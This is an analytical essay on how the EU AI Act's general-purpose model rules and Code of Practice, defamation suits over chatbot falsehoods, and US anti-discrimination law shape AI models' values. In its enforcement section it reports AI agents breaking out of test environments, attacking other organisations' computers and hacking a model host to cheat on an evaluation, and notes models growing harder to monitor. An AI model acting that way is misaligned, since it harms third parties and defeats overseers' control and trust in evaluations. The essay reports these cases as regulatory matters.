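Article 53 of the Act applies to nearly every company that supplies a general-purpose model in the EU, with exemptions for some open-source models. The company must document the model, inform businesses that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. Of these duties, only the documentation could reveal much about values. Under Annex XI, as published on the website of the non-profit Future of Life Institute, the documentation must include the key design choices with their "rationale and assumptions" and "what the model is designed to optimise for".

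An engineer could answer the second phrase truthfully without mentioning values, even though it seems to cover them. A company could write that it optimised the model first to predict text and then to score well with a reward model. Readers would not learn from this how the model handles the topic of immigration.

Annex XI's wording on design choices is more likely to cover model values. OpenAI's decision to let its models take a side when asked is arguably a key design choice, in which case the company would have to record its reasons. But the annex lists design choices under the "design specifications of the model and training process", next to training techniques and the relevance of the parameters, which favours an engineering reading. The annex does ask companies with the most advanced models to describe, where applicable, how they adapted them, including through alignment.

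Even on a generous reading, Article 53 only requires a company to document its choices. National authorities and the AI Office, the Commission body that supervises general-purpose models, receive the documentation only if they ask for it.

Article 55 adds duties only for developers of models with systemic risk. They must evaluate the model, assess and reduce its systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if training it took more than 10²⁵ computing operations.

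The Act defines a systemic risk as one "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of the most advanced models. The risk must also have a significant impact on the EU market, either because the models reach so many people or because they could harm public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or "society as a whole". The last two items could cover a wide range of values, but the requirement that the risk be specific to advanced capabilities excludes many of them. People who agreed on the definition later argued about which part mattered more.

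### From a bad tendency to a systemic risk

The Act leaves the details to a voluntary code, which companies can follow to show that they comply. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues drafted the safety and security chapter of this *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, which the Commission published in July 2025. A company that signs the chapter must always assess four risks:

- **Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm**, such as making it much easier to build a weapon.
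- **Loss of control**, meaning that people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model.
- **Cyber offence**, such as helping someone carry out large-scale attacks on critical infrastructure.
- **Harmful manipulation**, which the Code defines as the "strategic distortion of human behaviour or beliefs" by targeting large populations or important decision-makers.

The company must also look for other systemic risks. It lists possible risks, examines the nature and possible sources of each, and decides which ones are systemic. It then estimates how likely and how severe each systemic risk is. If a risk is unacceptable, the company may not go ahead until it has reduced that risk, for example by training the model to refuse certain requests.

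The Code addresses model values in its list of possible sources of risk. The list includes ten propensities, or tendencies to behave in certain ways. Several resemble failures of character, including "misalignment with human values (e.g. disregard for fundamental rights)", "discriminatory bias" and "lawlessness". The Code defines lawlessness as acting without reasonable regard to the legal duties a person in the model's position would have, or to the legally protected interests of the people it affects.

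A company doesn't breach the Code just because its model has one of these propensities. It only has to consider whether the propensity could cause a systemic risk. If the model slightly favoured men's CVs, for example, the company would ask whether this bias could do harm on the scale that the Act's definition requires. If it reasonably concluded that the bias couldn't, the chapter wouldn't require the company to remove it, although other laws might.

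The Code doesn't define "human values" or specify whose values count. Its one example, disregard for fundamental rights, is easiest to apply where the law has already settled the question. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights forbids states to send people to countries where they face a serious risk of torture, so a model that advised border guards to do this would clearly disregard fundamental rights. But the Charter doesn't set how many foreign workers a country should admit, so a model could argue for more work visas or for fewer and still respect every right in it.

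Harmful manipulation is the compulsory risk closest to the immigration question, and whether it applies depends largely on the word "strategic" in its definition. If a developer makes its chatbot always leave out one side's best arguments in order to influence an election, the definition fits well. If the chatbot leaves them out because of the tastes of the people who rated its answers, nobody had a strategy, and the definition probably doesn't fit. It is also hard to call it distortion when a user asks for the model's opinion and the model gives it openly.

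Companies also measure the four compulsory risks mainly by what a model can do, because they must define tiers for each risk in terms of capabilities and may add propensities. A tier for manipulation might depend on how many people in a trial change their minds after talking to the model. A very persuasive model that argued equally well for both sides would reach that tier, even though a clumsy model that always argued for the same side might not.

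### How discrimination came off the compulsory list

The Commission appointed 13 independent experts to write the Code, and they consulted hundreds of companies, researchers and campaign groups. In a statement reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, the experts responsible for the safety chapter say they come from industry, academia and policymaking.

The first two drafts of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, from late 2024, included large-scale discrimination among the risks that every signatory with an advanced model had to assess. The *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), published that March, moved it and other threats to fundamental rights to a second list, which companies only had to consider.

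The Act's definition offers a good argument for the change. A small, old model can discriminate against job applicants as easily as the newest one can, so discrimination isn't obviously specific to advanced capabilities. The harm also depends heavily on how someone uses the model. A developer can test before release whether its model gives useful advice on nerve agents, but it can't test every hiring process a customer might build. The Act's high-risk rules already cover hiring tools. AI companies also wanted a short list of risks that they could test for.

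Members of the European Parliament who had helped negotiate the Act protested to the Commission. They pointed out that the definition explicitly includes fundamental rights, and considered it undemocratic for a code of practice to narrow what lawmakers had agreed. Civil society groups added that discrimination by AI was already happening, while some of the risks still on the compulsory list were more speculative.

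The drafters had a reasonable case that bias isn't specific to advanced models. But the definition also explicitly mentions reach, which weakens their case because a single popular model can repeat the same bias in millions of decisions. The parliamentarians' complaint about authority is the legitimacy argument applied to the regulator's own rules, and it doesn't depend on whether bias is specific to advanced models. Even if the experts had drawn the line in a sensible place, voters hadn't elected them to decide which of the Act's protections companies had to take seriously.

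The final text is a compromise. Discrimination is still not on the list of four risks, but signatories must now draw on five types of risk when they compile their candidate risks, and one type is risks to fundamental rights. The text's examples include non-discrimination, freedom of expression, democratic processes and the concentration of power. Signatories have to describe to the AI Office how they considered the five types.

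A signatory must therefore examine the risk of discrimination, but it can conclude that the risk isn't systemic. If it finds that the risk is systemic, it has more freedom than with the four compulsory risks, because it may use other criteria where measurable tiers aren't suitable. Discrimination may also need to be reported as an incident. If a model's involvement leads to a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights, the company must report this within 15 days of finding out.

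The European Commission seems to read the duty broadly. Its *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists threats to fundamental rights alongside the four compulsory risks in describing what developers must address. A company that ignored such threats would be taking a risk, although a sentence in an announcement isn't a legal interpretation.

### The duty to report a spec

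Measure 7.1 of the Code comes closest to treating a model's values as a subject in their own right. Before a signatory puts an advanced model on the market, it must prepare a Model Report for the AI Office. Point 4 of the measure requires the report to specify how the company intends the model to operate, including:

1. the principles the model should follow;
2. how it should rank different kinds of principles and instructions;
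3. the topics on which it should refuse instructions;
4. the system prompt.

OpenAI's published Model Spec covers most of the first three, and a company can simply link to such a document. The AI Office receives the report, normally by the day the model goes on sale, with no redactions unless national security law requires them.

The Code doesn't say how detailed the specification has to be. Chan, a researcher at the think tank GovAI, argues that the duty covers only what bears significantly on systemic risk. He infers this from the specification's purpose, which is to help the AI Office judge whether a company's precautions are adequate. It can do this because developers use specifications to train models and to notice when a model goes wrong. The specification is also part of a report that is solely about systemic risk.

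On this reading, a rule against helping with chemical weapons must be detailed enough to show whether the model may still explain general facts about them. A company would also have to state any intended limits on its model's autonomy, a subject that an earlier version of Claude's constitution did not cover. Chan suggests that if the AI Office suspected an omission, it could look for clues elsewhere. For example, a company that tests its model for flattery presumably intends it not to flatter.

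The literal wording is broader, because it refers to the principles the model should follow without limiting them to dangerous subjects. However, under one of the chapter's recitals, every measure is to be interpreted in light of the aim of assessing and reducing systemic risk, which supports Chan's reading. Markus Anderljung, a vice-chair of the group that drafted the chapter, also commented on Chan's brief, though neither he nor Chan can bind the AI Office.

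Chan has a practical reason for reading the duty on rankings narrowly too. He says that the Model Spec's more than 30 principles create over 800 potential conflicts between pairs. That figure looks too high. Thirty principles form 435 pairs (30 × 29 / 2), and it would take 41 to exceed 800. Counting each pair twice gives 870, but a conflict between honesty and secrecy is the same in either order. Chan's point still holds, and dividing the principles more finely strengthens it. The 225 clauses in OpenAI's own compliance test form 25,200 pairs, more than any company could describe. Chan would therefore require companies to describe only the conflicts that significantly affect systemic risk, such as honesty against withholding dangerous information.

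One of Chan's examples suggests that a company can't leave its rule on political opinions out of the report. He thinks Grok's instruction to stay non-partisan could reduce the risk of manipulation, and a rule about whether a chatbot may take sides on immigration bears on the same risk. OpenAI's rule against lecturing a user who wants a business plan for a tobacco company doesn't bear on that risk, so it could be left out. Even the narrow reading therefore covers some of the values that people dispute most, provided the company accepts that its model could manipulate people on a large scale.

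System prompts raise a further problem, because a company can run one model with many of them. Chan argues that the company must report the prompts for all its own products, but not those written by outside developers, since it can't foresee them. If a political party built a campaign chatbot on another company's model and told it to argue for closed borders, the model's specification wouldn't show this. According to Chan, in March 2026 xAI published prompts for its main Grok products and Anthropic published them for its apps, while OpenAI and Google DeepMind published none.

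The reported prompt also has to match the one in use. Chan warns that routine updates or unauthorised changes can create a mismatch, and he cites the antisemitic posts Grok produced in July 2025. He suggests the AI Office could compare reported prompts with those outsiders extract from the products, although such extracts aren't always reliable.

### What the company doesn't have to explain

A signatory has to justify its conclusion that the model's risks are acceptable, but not the principles it sets for the model's behavior. For example, it can report that its model declines to take sides on immigration without saying why it preferred this to presenting several views, who approved the rule, or whether anyone outside the company had a say.

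Under the Code, members of the public can be a source of evidence about harm. When signatories gather background information about a risk, they may use surveys, community consultations and interviews with lay people to learn how models affect people, but they are free to choose other methods.

A company also doesn't need permission to change its principles. It must update its Model Report before releasing a deliberate change if the change seriously undermines its argument that the risks are acceptable. A modest change in how a model discusses politics, such as OpenAI's latest change to its rule on political opinions, probably doesn't. Otherwise, the company must send an updated report on its most capable models at least every six months if their behaviour or capabilities have changed at all, with a log of what changed and why. The AI Office could therefore learn about OpenAI's new rule months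 after users had started getting different answers.

### How much the public sees

The public has no right to read the Model Report. Signatories must publish a summarised version only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks, and they may remove sensitive commercial information. The summary must outline the results of the risk assessment and the precautions, but the Code doesn't require it to include the model's principles, refusal topics or system prompt. A company may not have to publish a summary if its new model is no riskier than one it has already assessed.

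People can read the rules behind ChatGPT and Claude because OpenAI and Anthropic chose to publish them. A competitor could give the AI Office a full specification, publish none of it and still comply with the Code.

Independent researchers get somewhat more access. Signatories must give enough outside evaluators free access to their most capable models, including versions with the fewest safeguards, so they can study systemic risks after release. The company may not retaliate against evaluators who follow the agreed conditions, and normally can't delay publication by more than 30 business days. A researcher could use this access to study whether a model manipulates voters and then tell the public what they found. But the company sets the criteria for choosing evaluators, and can refuse this access for a model it considers no riskier than an earlier one.

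### Who signed

Euronews (2025) counted 26 companies among the first to sign. The European Commission's list now includes Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. It doesn't include Meta or any of the large Chinese developers, whose open models people can download and run themselves.

Meta refused to sign because it considered the Code a restriction on innovation and thought Europe was "heading down the wrong path on AI". It still has to obey the Act. Under the Commission's guidelines, a company that doesn't sign should explain how it complies, for instance by comparing its own measures with those in the Code. If Meta didn't provide a model specification, it would then have to explain why. That is weaker than a duty to provide one, because the Act itself never mentions model specifications.

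Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. In a statement quoted in The Standard's *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security*, the company said "xAI supports AI safety" but objected to other parts of the rules as bad for innovation. The chapter it signed contains the duty to report principles and system prompts, so the partial signature matters less for values than it might seem. xAI did not sign the transparency chapter, which includes a standard form for technical documentation, so it has to show another way that it meets Article 53.

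### The first months of enforcement

Companies have had to follow these rules since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now demand information, test models, require a company to reduce a risk, and restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Fines can reach 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover. According to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*, the AI Office prefers to start with informal technical discussions and will use its powers when discussions are not enough.

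The EU AI Office has few people to supervise general-purpose models. Its evaluation unit has 36 people according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026), and 38 according to *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team* (McNeil, 2026). The think tank Pour Demain recommended at least 160 staff for this work by 2030, as Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* reports.

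The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. The lawyer Andreas Mätzler, whose firm represents AI companies, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that they were less simple than their title, "Simple request for information", suggested. Companies with the most advanced models got extra questions about Article 55. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, described the subjects to the news site Euractiv (*L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*). The Commission asked how developers protect their models from theft, how much access they give outside evaluators, and how they monitor use after release. It also asked more than 30 companies about copyright. Virkkunen didn't mention principles, refusals or political bias.

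The Commission sent its next requests in October, to OpenAI and Anthropic, after AI agents from both companies had broken out of test environments that summer and attacked other organisations' computers. OpenAI's models had hacked the model-hosting company Hugging Face to cheat on an evaluation. According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), the Commission asked how many incidents there had been, whether they affected anyone in the EU and what the companies had changed. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

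Formal investigations could open in December 2026 or January 2027, according to a Bloomberg article cited in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). The Commission says only that it is still assessing the replies. The companies may have a defence, because the Act exempts research and both sets of attacks happened during testing.

These cases are partly about model values. A model that breaks into another company's servers to cheat on a test shows at least two of the propensities in the Code, misalignment with human intent and lawlessness. But hardly anyone thinks a model should behave like that, so the AI Office can object without taking sides in a moral dispute.

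It would also need to check what companies tell it. In an open letter that Uuk summarises, campaign groups, researchers and two members of the European Parliament complain that the most demanding duties rest on developers' own declarations, and they want the EU to verify claims such as evaluation results. Specs need checking too, because models often depart from the rules their developers publish. A unit of fewer than 40 people could run the compliance tests that researchers have built, but only for a few companies and a few clauses at a time. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, one of the organisations behind an earlier letter urging active enforcement, thinks the office should concentrate on the few companies with the most capable models. In Tech Policy Press's *Brussels gains new AI Act enforcement powers as autonomous AI tests regulators*, she said the first three to six months would probably "set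 the tone for years".

Ordinary users have no formal way to complain that a developer has broken the rules for general-purpose models. PPC Land's *EU AI Office opens three complaint routes covering Google and Meta systems* explains who can use each route. Businesses that build on a model may complain about breaches of Articles 53 to 55, but they must give their names, and the developer they depend on may later read the file. People who work with a developer can report violations anonymously. The general complaints form is open to anyone but excludes Articles 53 to 55. A user could report on it that a chatbot covered by the AI Office pretends to be human, but not that the chatbot's developer ignored a risk to democratic debate.

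### What could the AI Office do about a slanted answer?

Suppose a developer retrains its chatbot to argue for lower immigration whenever someone raises the subject. The table shows how each rule would apply.

| Rule | What the developer would have to do | Who would find out |
|---|---|---|
| Article 53 and Annex XI | Perhaps record the reasons, if this is a key design choice | The AI Office and national authorities, on request |
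| Propensities and other risks in the Code | Consider whether the slant could seriously harm democratic processes or fundamental rights | The AI Office |
| Harmful manipulation | Assess the risk, and reduce it if unacceptable | The AI Office, and the public if a summary is necessary |
| Measure 7.1, point 4 | Report the principle, if it bears on systemic risk | The AI Office |

The AI Office could ask for the specification and the system prompt, then test the model. If the specification called for balance but the tests found a slant, the developer would have either failed to control its model or misdescribed it. Either finding would be serious, and the office could act on it without taking a position on immigration.

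If the developer had reported the slant honestly, the office would have a harder case, because Articles 53 and 55 don't require a model to be neutral. The office would have to show that the slant created a systemic risk, most plausibly manipulation, and that the developer hadn't reduced that risk enough. It might succeed against a dominant chatbot just before an election, but it would probably fail against a small one whose political slant was disclosed on its home page.

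The rules go well beyond disclosure for a small group of values and govern their substance. A developer that wanted its most advanced model to help anyone who asked for a biological weapon could not release the model without breaking its commitments under the Code, even if it reported the principle openly. The Commission could also order the model off the market. On political and moral questions that don't threaten large-scale harm, a developer at most has to tell the regulator what it decided, and on Chan's reading it often doesn't have to do that.

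Many people would prefer this, because they wouldn't want a small office in Brussels to decide how chatbots discuss immigration. But a regulator could leave that decision to developers and still require them to publish it. Under the present rules, the developer in the example could fully report its new principle to the AI Office, and the voters whose opinions it hoped to change might never learn of it.

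## What does defamation law make models do?

Chatbots sometimes invent a crime and attribute it to a real person. The EU's rules for general-purpose models offer that person very little help, but defamation law, which protects people's reputations against false statements of fact, may let them sue. Defamation law applies to developers of any size and to systems in any risk tier.

The details of defamation law vary by country and by American state. In Georgia, according to *Plaintiff's Brief in Opposition to Defendant's Motion for Summary Judgment* (2025), a claimant must show that the defendant made a false and damaging statement about him to a third party, was at fault, and caused him harm. If the statement accuses him of a crime, he doesn't have to prove the harm. Section 230, an American law, shields websites from claims over what their users post, but Volokh and Bambauer argue in *Can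 AI Libel You?* that it doesn't protect content that a company's own AI generates.

These requirements developed for people who choose their words. They are all awkward to apply to a language model because it composes a new answer for each user, and normally no employee reads that answer first.

### An accusation that its only reader didn't believe

In May 2023 the journalist Frederick Riehl asked ChatGPT to summarise a real lawsuit by the Second Amendment Foundation, an American gun-rights group, and gave it a link. According to AEI, ChatGPT replied that it couldn't read documents. After Riehl tried twice more, it produced a summary in which Mark Walters, a radio host, was accused of embezzling the foundation's money. ChatGPT had made up the accusation, and Walters sued OpenAI.

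A Georgia judge ruled for OpenAI in May 2025, without a trial. Goldman (2025), in *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, quotes the order at length. Riehl knew that ChatGPT sometimes invented things and had seen OpenAI's warnings, so the judge held that a reasonable reader in his position wouldn't have taken the output as "actual facts". She also found no evidence that OpenAI was at fault, and Walters had admitted that he suffered no harm.

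Goldman thinks the case was too weak to teach much, but he notes that if disclaimers are enough to defeat a claim, lawsuits of this kind will fail. Walters's lawyers had objected to giving disclaimers that effect, comparing OpenAI to a neighbourhood gossip who begins every story by saying it might not be true. They also argued that the disclaimers should have counted against OpenAI because they proved it knew it was circulating falsehoods.

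Google has relied on disclaimers too, with less success so far. James Keene, a former FBI operative, alleges that in May 2025 Google's AI Overviews, the summaries that appear above ordinary search results, described him as serving a life sentence for murdering three women. The summaries may have confused him with the suspected serial killer he befriends in prison in *Black Bird*, a television series based on his story. Google argued that ordinary users wouldn't believe the summaries conveyed facts, according to Mealey's *Google* (2026). In September 2026 a federal judge in Illinois let part of the case go ahead, partly because the two sides disputed whether a disclaimer had appeared, as Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026) reports.

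A court in Munich rejected the argument outright in May 2026. When people searched for either of two German publishers with the word "scam", which Google's autocomplete suggested, Google's AI summary began with "Yes" and described subscription traps and other dubious practices. *Google Found Responsible for AI-Generated Search Results* explains that the system had confused the publishers with other companies. Google argued that users could check the links and knew not to trust AI blindly. The journalist Richard Connor reports that the judges held the summary to be a self-contained statement that gave readers no sign it was unreliable. They ordered Google to stop spreading the claims, with a maximum fine of €250,000 per violation, according to PPC Land's *A German judge just made Google responsible for what its AI says*. Google said it would appeal.

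The Munich court has the better argument about search summaries. A company that places its own answer above the links presumably expects people to read it, and many will read nothing else. The Georgia ruling makes more sense for the facts of its case, since the one person who saw the accusation didn't believe it.

### Whose state of mind counts?

Someone defamed by a newspaper can buy a copy of the article that everyone else read. A chatbot's answers vary, so someone who asks it about themselves may not see what it told other people. People often discover a falsehood this way, but the answer they get doesn't count as publication, because no third party has seen it.

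Robby Starbuck, an American activist who campaigns against corporate diversity programmes, faced this problem when he sued Google in Delaware in October 2025. He listed 22 outputs from the previous ten weeks, including accusations of rape and a claim that he had shot a man in the leg. Google didn't contend that any of them were true, but said Starbuck hadn't shown who received them. His main evidence was a response from Google's own AI that put the number of users who got false statements about him at 2,843,917. Google pointed out that he was relying on a figure from an AI that he said habitually produced falsehoods.

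Judge Meghan Adams (2026) refused to dismiss *Starbuck v. Google LLC* that July. At this early stage, a Delaware judge asks only whether the claimant could conceivably succeed, and Adams thought the figure could be right. Starbuck will have to produce real recipients later, which his lawyer conceded may be difficult.

Fault is even harder to prove. In the United States, a public figure must prove "actual malice", which means that the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was, and doesn't require spite. When the defendant is a company, the claimant must show that the people responsible for the publication had this state of mind. But nobody at Google wrote the sentences about Starbuck, and perhaps nobody there read them until he complained.

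The case may therefore depend on Starbuck's complaints. He wrote to Google's legal department on 31 July and 12 August 2025, and all 22 outputs came after the second letter. If the letters identified the falsehoods and the people who could have corrected them did nothing, a jury might find actual malice. Keene relies on the same theory. He says Google privately apologised to him for an "unknown error" in 2025 and was still publishing falsehoods about him in September 2026.

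Starbuck also alleges that Google's AI admitted to a "deliberate, engineered bias" against people whose politics Google's executives dislike. Calvert (2026), in *Defamation by AI Hallucination*, discusses this unusual way of proving malice, which Adams called "sensational" before letting it proceed. A model's account of its own design is poor evidence, since a model can invent such an account as easily as it can invent a criminal record. Internal documents would be stronger evidence. If they confirmed the bias, a defamation court would be penalising a developer for its model's political values, although only because those values had produced false statements about one man.

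Adams took no position on whether AI output can be defamatory, which Google had assumed for the purposes of its motion. Her decision was therefore narrower than the headlines suggested.

### A solar company with cancelled contracts

People who aren't public figures usually have to prove only negligence. *Google Missed Key Deadline in Suit Alleging Google's AI Libeled Business* (The Volokh Conspiracy, 2026) says Wolf River Electric, which installs solar panels in Minnesota, has a considerably stronger case than earlier claimants had. The company appears not to be a public figure, and it can point to lost money.

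Late in 2024, Wolf River, a Minnesota solar company, noticed that customers were cancelling contracts. Former customers said they had read on Google that Wolf River had settled a lawsuit with the state's attorney general over deceptive sales, according to PPC Land's *Minnesota solar company sues Google over false AI-generated claims*. The state had never sued Wolf River, and the company says none of the sources that Google's AI Overviews cited for the story contained it. In March 2025 another customer cancelled a $150,000 contract, even though the chief executive had explained that the story was false. Wolf River put its losses for 2024 at $24.7 million and later estimated its total damages at $110 million to $210 million. In January 2026 a federal judge sent the case back to a Minnesota court because Google had missed a deadline, so no court had yet ruled on whether Google was negligent.

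Walters had argued that OpenAI was negligent to release ChatGPT at all when it knew the model would make things up. The Georgia judge replied that this would make OpenAI liable for every error, however careful it had been, which is strict liability (the rule in many product defect suits) and not negligence. To prove negligence, Walters needed to show what a reasonable publisher in OpenAI's position would have done, and he offered no evidence of that. Goldman sees a difficulty with this test because OpenAI, as the leading company, more or less sets the industry standard by which a court would judge it, while a smaller developer might struggle to keep up.

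### What a cautious developer does

Together, the rulings give developers reasons to display warnings, act on complaints, and be careful with summaries about named people or companies. Some of the resulting changes benefit everybody. OpenAI's expert testified that the company had gone to great lengths to reduce invented answers, and a model that falsely accuses fewer people of crimes is more informative and less likely to damage reputations.

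The value choice arises when information is probably, but not certainly, true. Suppose a model receives 1,000 questions about whether a local builder has been in legal trouble, and it would answer 980 correctly and 20 with a false accusation. Each correct answer saves a customer $500 on average, and each false one costs a builder $10,000. The correct answers would save customers $490,000 and the false ones would cost builders $200,000, so people gain overall if the model answers. But as with product liability, only the people harmed by an answer can sue, so a developer that considered only legal costs would have the model decline all 1,000 questions.

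Newspapers also drop stories for fear of being sued, but they have to publish stories to survive. A chatbot company loses very little if its model won't discuss a particular builder.

Developers do sometimes appear to stop a model from discussing a person at all. In late 2024, users noticed that ChatGPT broke off whenever it was about to write certain names. One was Brian Hood, an Australian mayor who had threatened to sue OpenAI because ChatGPT described him as guilty in a bribery scandal that he had helped to expose. Another was Jonathan Turley, a law professor whom ChatGPT had falsely accused of sexual harassment. Their complaints probably led to the blocks, though this is an inference. A filter like this prevents false statements about a person, but it also blocks true ones, as well as statements about anyone else with the same name.

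European data protection law creates similar pressure. It requires personal data to be accurate, and people can complain to a regulator without proving fault or financial loss. Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian with no criminal record, filed a complaint in March 2025 with help from the privacy group noyb. ChatGPT had said he was convicted of murdering two of his sons, and had mixed this with correct details such as his home town. In an earlier complaint about a wrong date of birth, noyb said OpenAI had told the claimant that it couldn't correct the date and could only block it, which would have affected other information about him too.

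Correction channels also have a weakness, because people with an embarrassing past can complain as easily as people whom a model has defamed. The distinctions in Keene's case are fine. He has written about his own drug conviction, but his amended complaint objects to a summary that called him a "former drug-dealing kingpin" and to others that mentioned guns. Checking such details takes time, and Google could avoid that work by no longer summarising his past at all. A court rules on whether a particular statement was false and who was to blame, but it doesn't decide how certain an accusation should be before a model repeats it. The developer sets that threshold, usually without disclosing it.

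### Has the public already decided?

One could see all this as public control of AI working well, since legislatures and courts have spent centuries deciding how far to protect reputations when people also need to speak freely. The American rule on actual malice comes from *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964), in which the Supreme Court protected a newspaper that had printed a civil rights advertisement containing factual errors. Judges wanted to leave critics of the powerful some "breathing room", as a later court quoted by Adams put it. Under German law, by contrast, a claimant who wants a court to stop a false statement doesn't have to prove fault.

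Defamation law meets several of Abiri's tests for legitimacy better than any developer's spec does. Recognised institutions made the rules, judges publish their reasons, and an injured person gets a hearing from someone the company doesn't employ. For plain fabrications, such as the murders attributed to Holmen, a new public process would probably add little.

But that balance was designed for human speakers. The Supreme Court gave journalists room for honest mistakes because it feared they would otherwise keep quiet about officials. A model has no honest belief to protect, although its users have an interest in hearing about officials. So far, trial judges have had to decide whether the same balance should apply to models as they rule on particular disputes.

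Many lawsuits also end before a judge decides them. Starbuck had earlier sued Meta, whose AI falsely linked him to the January 2021 riot at the US Capitol. They settled in August 2025, and Meta agreed to take him on as an adviser on political bias in its AI. The lawsuit was about false statements, but the settlement gave one activist a say in how a widely used model handles politics. He may give excellent advice, but no public body chose him, and people with other politics had no part in the agreement.

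### What nobody can sue over

Defamation law protects only claimants whom readers can identify, and it generally doesn't cover opinions. When Starbuck first complained to Google in 2023, he said that its chatbot Bard, the predecessor of Gemini, would argue for his execution when asked. Claims Journal (2026) lists those arguments among the outputs for which the ruling could make Google liable. But the 22 statements in Adams's opinion, all false claims of fact from 2025, don't include them. Most people would find an argument for killing a man worse than a mistaken report that he lied about military service, but he is suing only over the second.

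Defamation law also hears only from those who can afford to sue or find a lawyer willing to take the risk.

A chatbot that argues that the country should admit fewer immigrants defames no one. Even if it falsely claimed that most immigrants were criminals, an individual immigrant usually couldn't win a defamation suit under American law, because the group is too large for the claim to be about any one member. If the chatbot falsely claimed that a named minister supports immigration because she was bribed, she could sue. The developer could then stop its model from mentioning her without changing the model's argument about immigration.

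## What does anti-discrimination law make models do?

Defamation law rarely helps when a chatbot maligns a group. Anti-discrimination law protects groups, but mainly when someone makes a decision about one of their members, such as whether to hire her or lend her money. Employers and lenders now use AI for many of these decisions, so their models have to respect non-discrimination, a value that legislatures chose openly, although people still disagree about what it requires.

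### Treatment and impact

American law distinguishes two kinds of discrimination. **Disparate treatment** means treating someone worse because of a protected characteristic such as race, sex or age, as when an employer sets its software to reject women. **Disparate impact** occurs when a rule or tool has a worse effect on a protected group than on others, whether or not anyone intended it.

The Supreme Court recognised disparate impact in *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971). A North Carolina power company required a high-school diploma and aptitude tests for its better jobs. About 34 per cent of the state's white men had finished high school, compared with 12 per cent of its Black men. The company couldn't show that the requirements had anything to do with doing the jobs well, so it lost, even though the lower courts had found no intent to discriminate. Congress wrote the doctrine into statute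 in 1991.

An employer can defend a rule with a disparate impact by proving that the rule is job-related and necessary for the business. For example, a fire service can make recruits carry heavy hoses even if fewer women pass. The claimant can still win by identifying an alternative that would serve the employer equally well and exclude fewer people.

Discrimination by AI is often unintended. Reuters reported in 2018 that Amazon had abandoned an experimental hiring tool because it marked down CVs containing the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain". The tool had learned from ten years of CVs, mostly from men. Under disparate impact law, a rejected applicant wouldn't need to prove that anyone at Amazon intended to discriminate.

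### The four-fifths rule

In 1978, federal agencies adopted a rule of thumb for spotting a disparate impact. An investigator divides one group's selection rate by the rate of the most successful group, and a result below 0.80 signals a possible problem. If 50 of 100 men and 35 of 100 women pass a screen, the ratio is

0.35 / 0.50 = 0.70.

The screen fails because it would have needed to pass 40 women. The ratio doesn't depend on the number of applicants. It is also 0.70 if 10 of 20 men and 7 of 20 women pass, but chance could easily explain a gap of three people. With 100 people in each group and the same pass rates, chance alone would produce a gap that large less than 5 per cent of the time. Courts therefore also consider statistical significance.

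A developer that finds a ratio of 0.70 could drop a criterion that has little to do with the job, or lower the pass mark for everyone. It couldn't give women a lower pass mark, because that would be disparate treatment, and in 1991 Congress banned separate cut-off scores in employment tests.

The two doctrines can conflict. The city of New Haven threw out the results of its firefighters' promotion exams because hardly any Black candidates had scored high enough, and it feared a disparate impact suit. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the Supreme Court held that the city had discriminated against the mostly white firefighters who had done well, because it lacked strong evidence that it would have lost such a suit.

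### Why one tool can't satisfy every measure of fairness

In the earlier hiring example, 60 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women were qualified, and even software that made no mistakes failed one of two fairness tests. When software makes mistakes, as real software does, fairness measures based on accuracy also conflict with one another.

Suppose that, for each sex, the software passes 80 per cent of the qualified applicants, and 80 per cent of the people it passes are qualified.

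| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified applicants | 60 | 40 |
| Qualified applicants who pass | 48 | 32 |
| Unqualified applicants who pass | 12 | 8 |
| Share of those passing who are qualified | 48/60 = 80% | 32/40 = 80% |
| Share of unqualified applicants who pass | 12/40 = 30% | 8/60 = 13% |
| Overall selection rate | 60% | 40% |

An employer would find the software equally reliable for both sexes. But an unqualified man is more than twice as likely to be selected as an unqualified woman, and the ratio of selection rates is 0.67, which fails the four-fifths rule.

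Better engineering could shrink the gap in errors but not remove it unless the software became perfect. Let *p* be the share of a group that is qualified, *t* the share of its qualified members who pass, and *v* the share of those passing who are qualified. The qualified people who pass make up *pt* of the group, so everyone who passes makes up *pt*/*v*, and the unqualified people who pass make up the difference. Dividing that difference by 1 − *p*, the unqualified share of the group, gives the rate at which unqualified people pass:

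*f* = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − *v*)/*v* × *t*.

If *t* and *v* are the same for both groups but *p* isn't, *f* has to differ too, unless the software never passes an unqualified person or never passes a qualified one. The statistician Alexandra Chouldechova published this relationship in 2017, while studying software that predicts whether criminal defendants will reoffend. Journalists at ProPublica had found that Black defendants who didn't reoffend were more likely than white ones to have been rated high-risk. The software's maker replied that a high score was about equally reliable for both races, which could be true at the same time as ProPublica's finding.

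Someone therefore has to decide which kind of equality matters most. An employer may care mainly that the people it interviews are qualified. A rejected applicant may care more that equally qualified people have the same chance of an interview. Someone who thinks fewer women are qualified because of past discrimination may want men and women selected at similar rates, though others may disagree because they think employers should judge applicants by their current qualifications.

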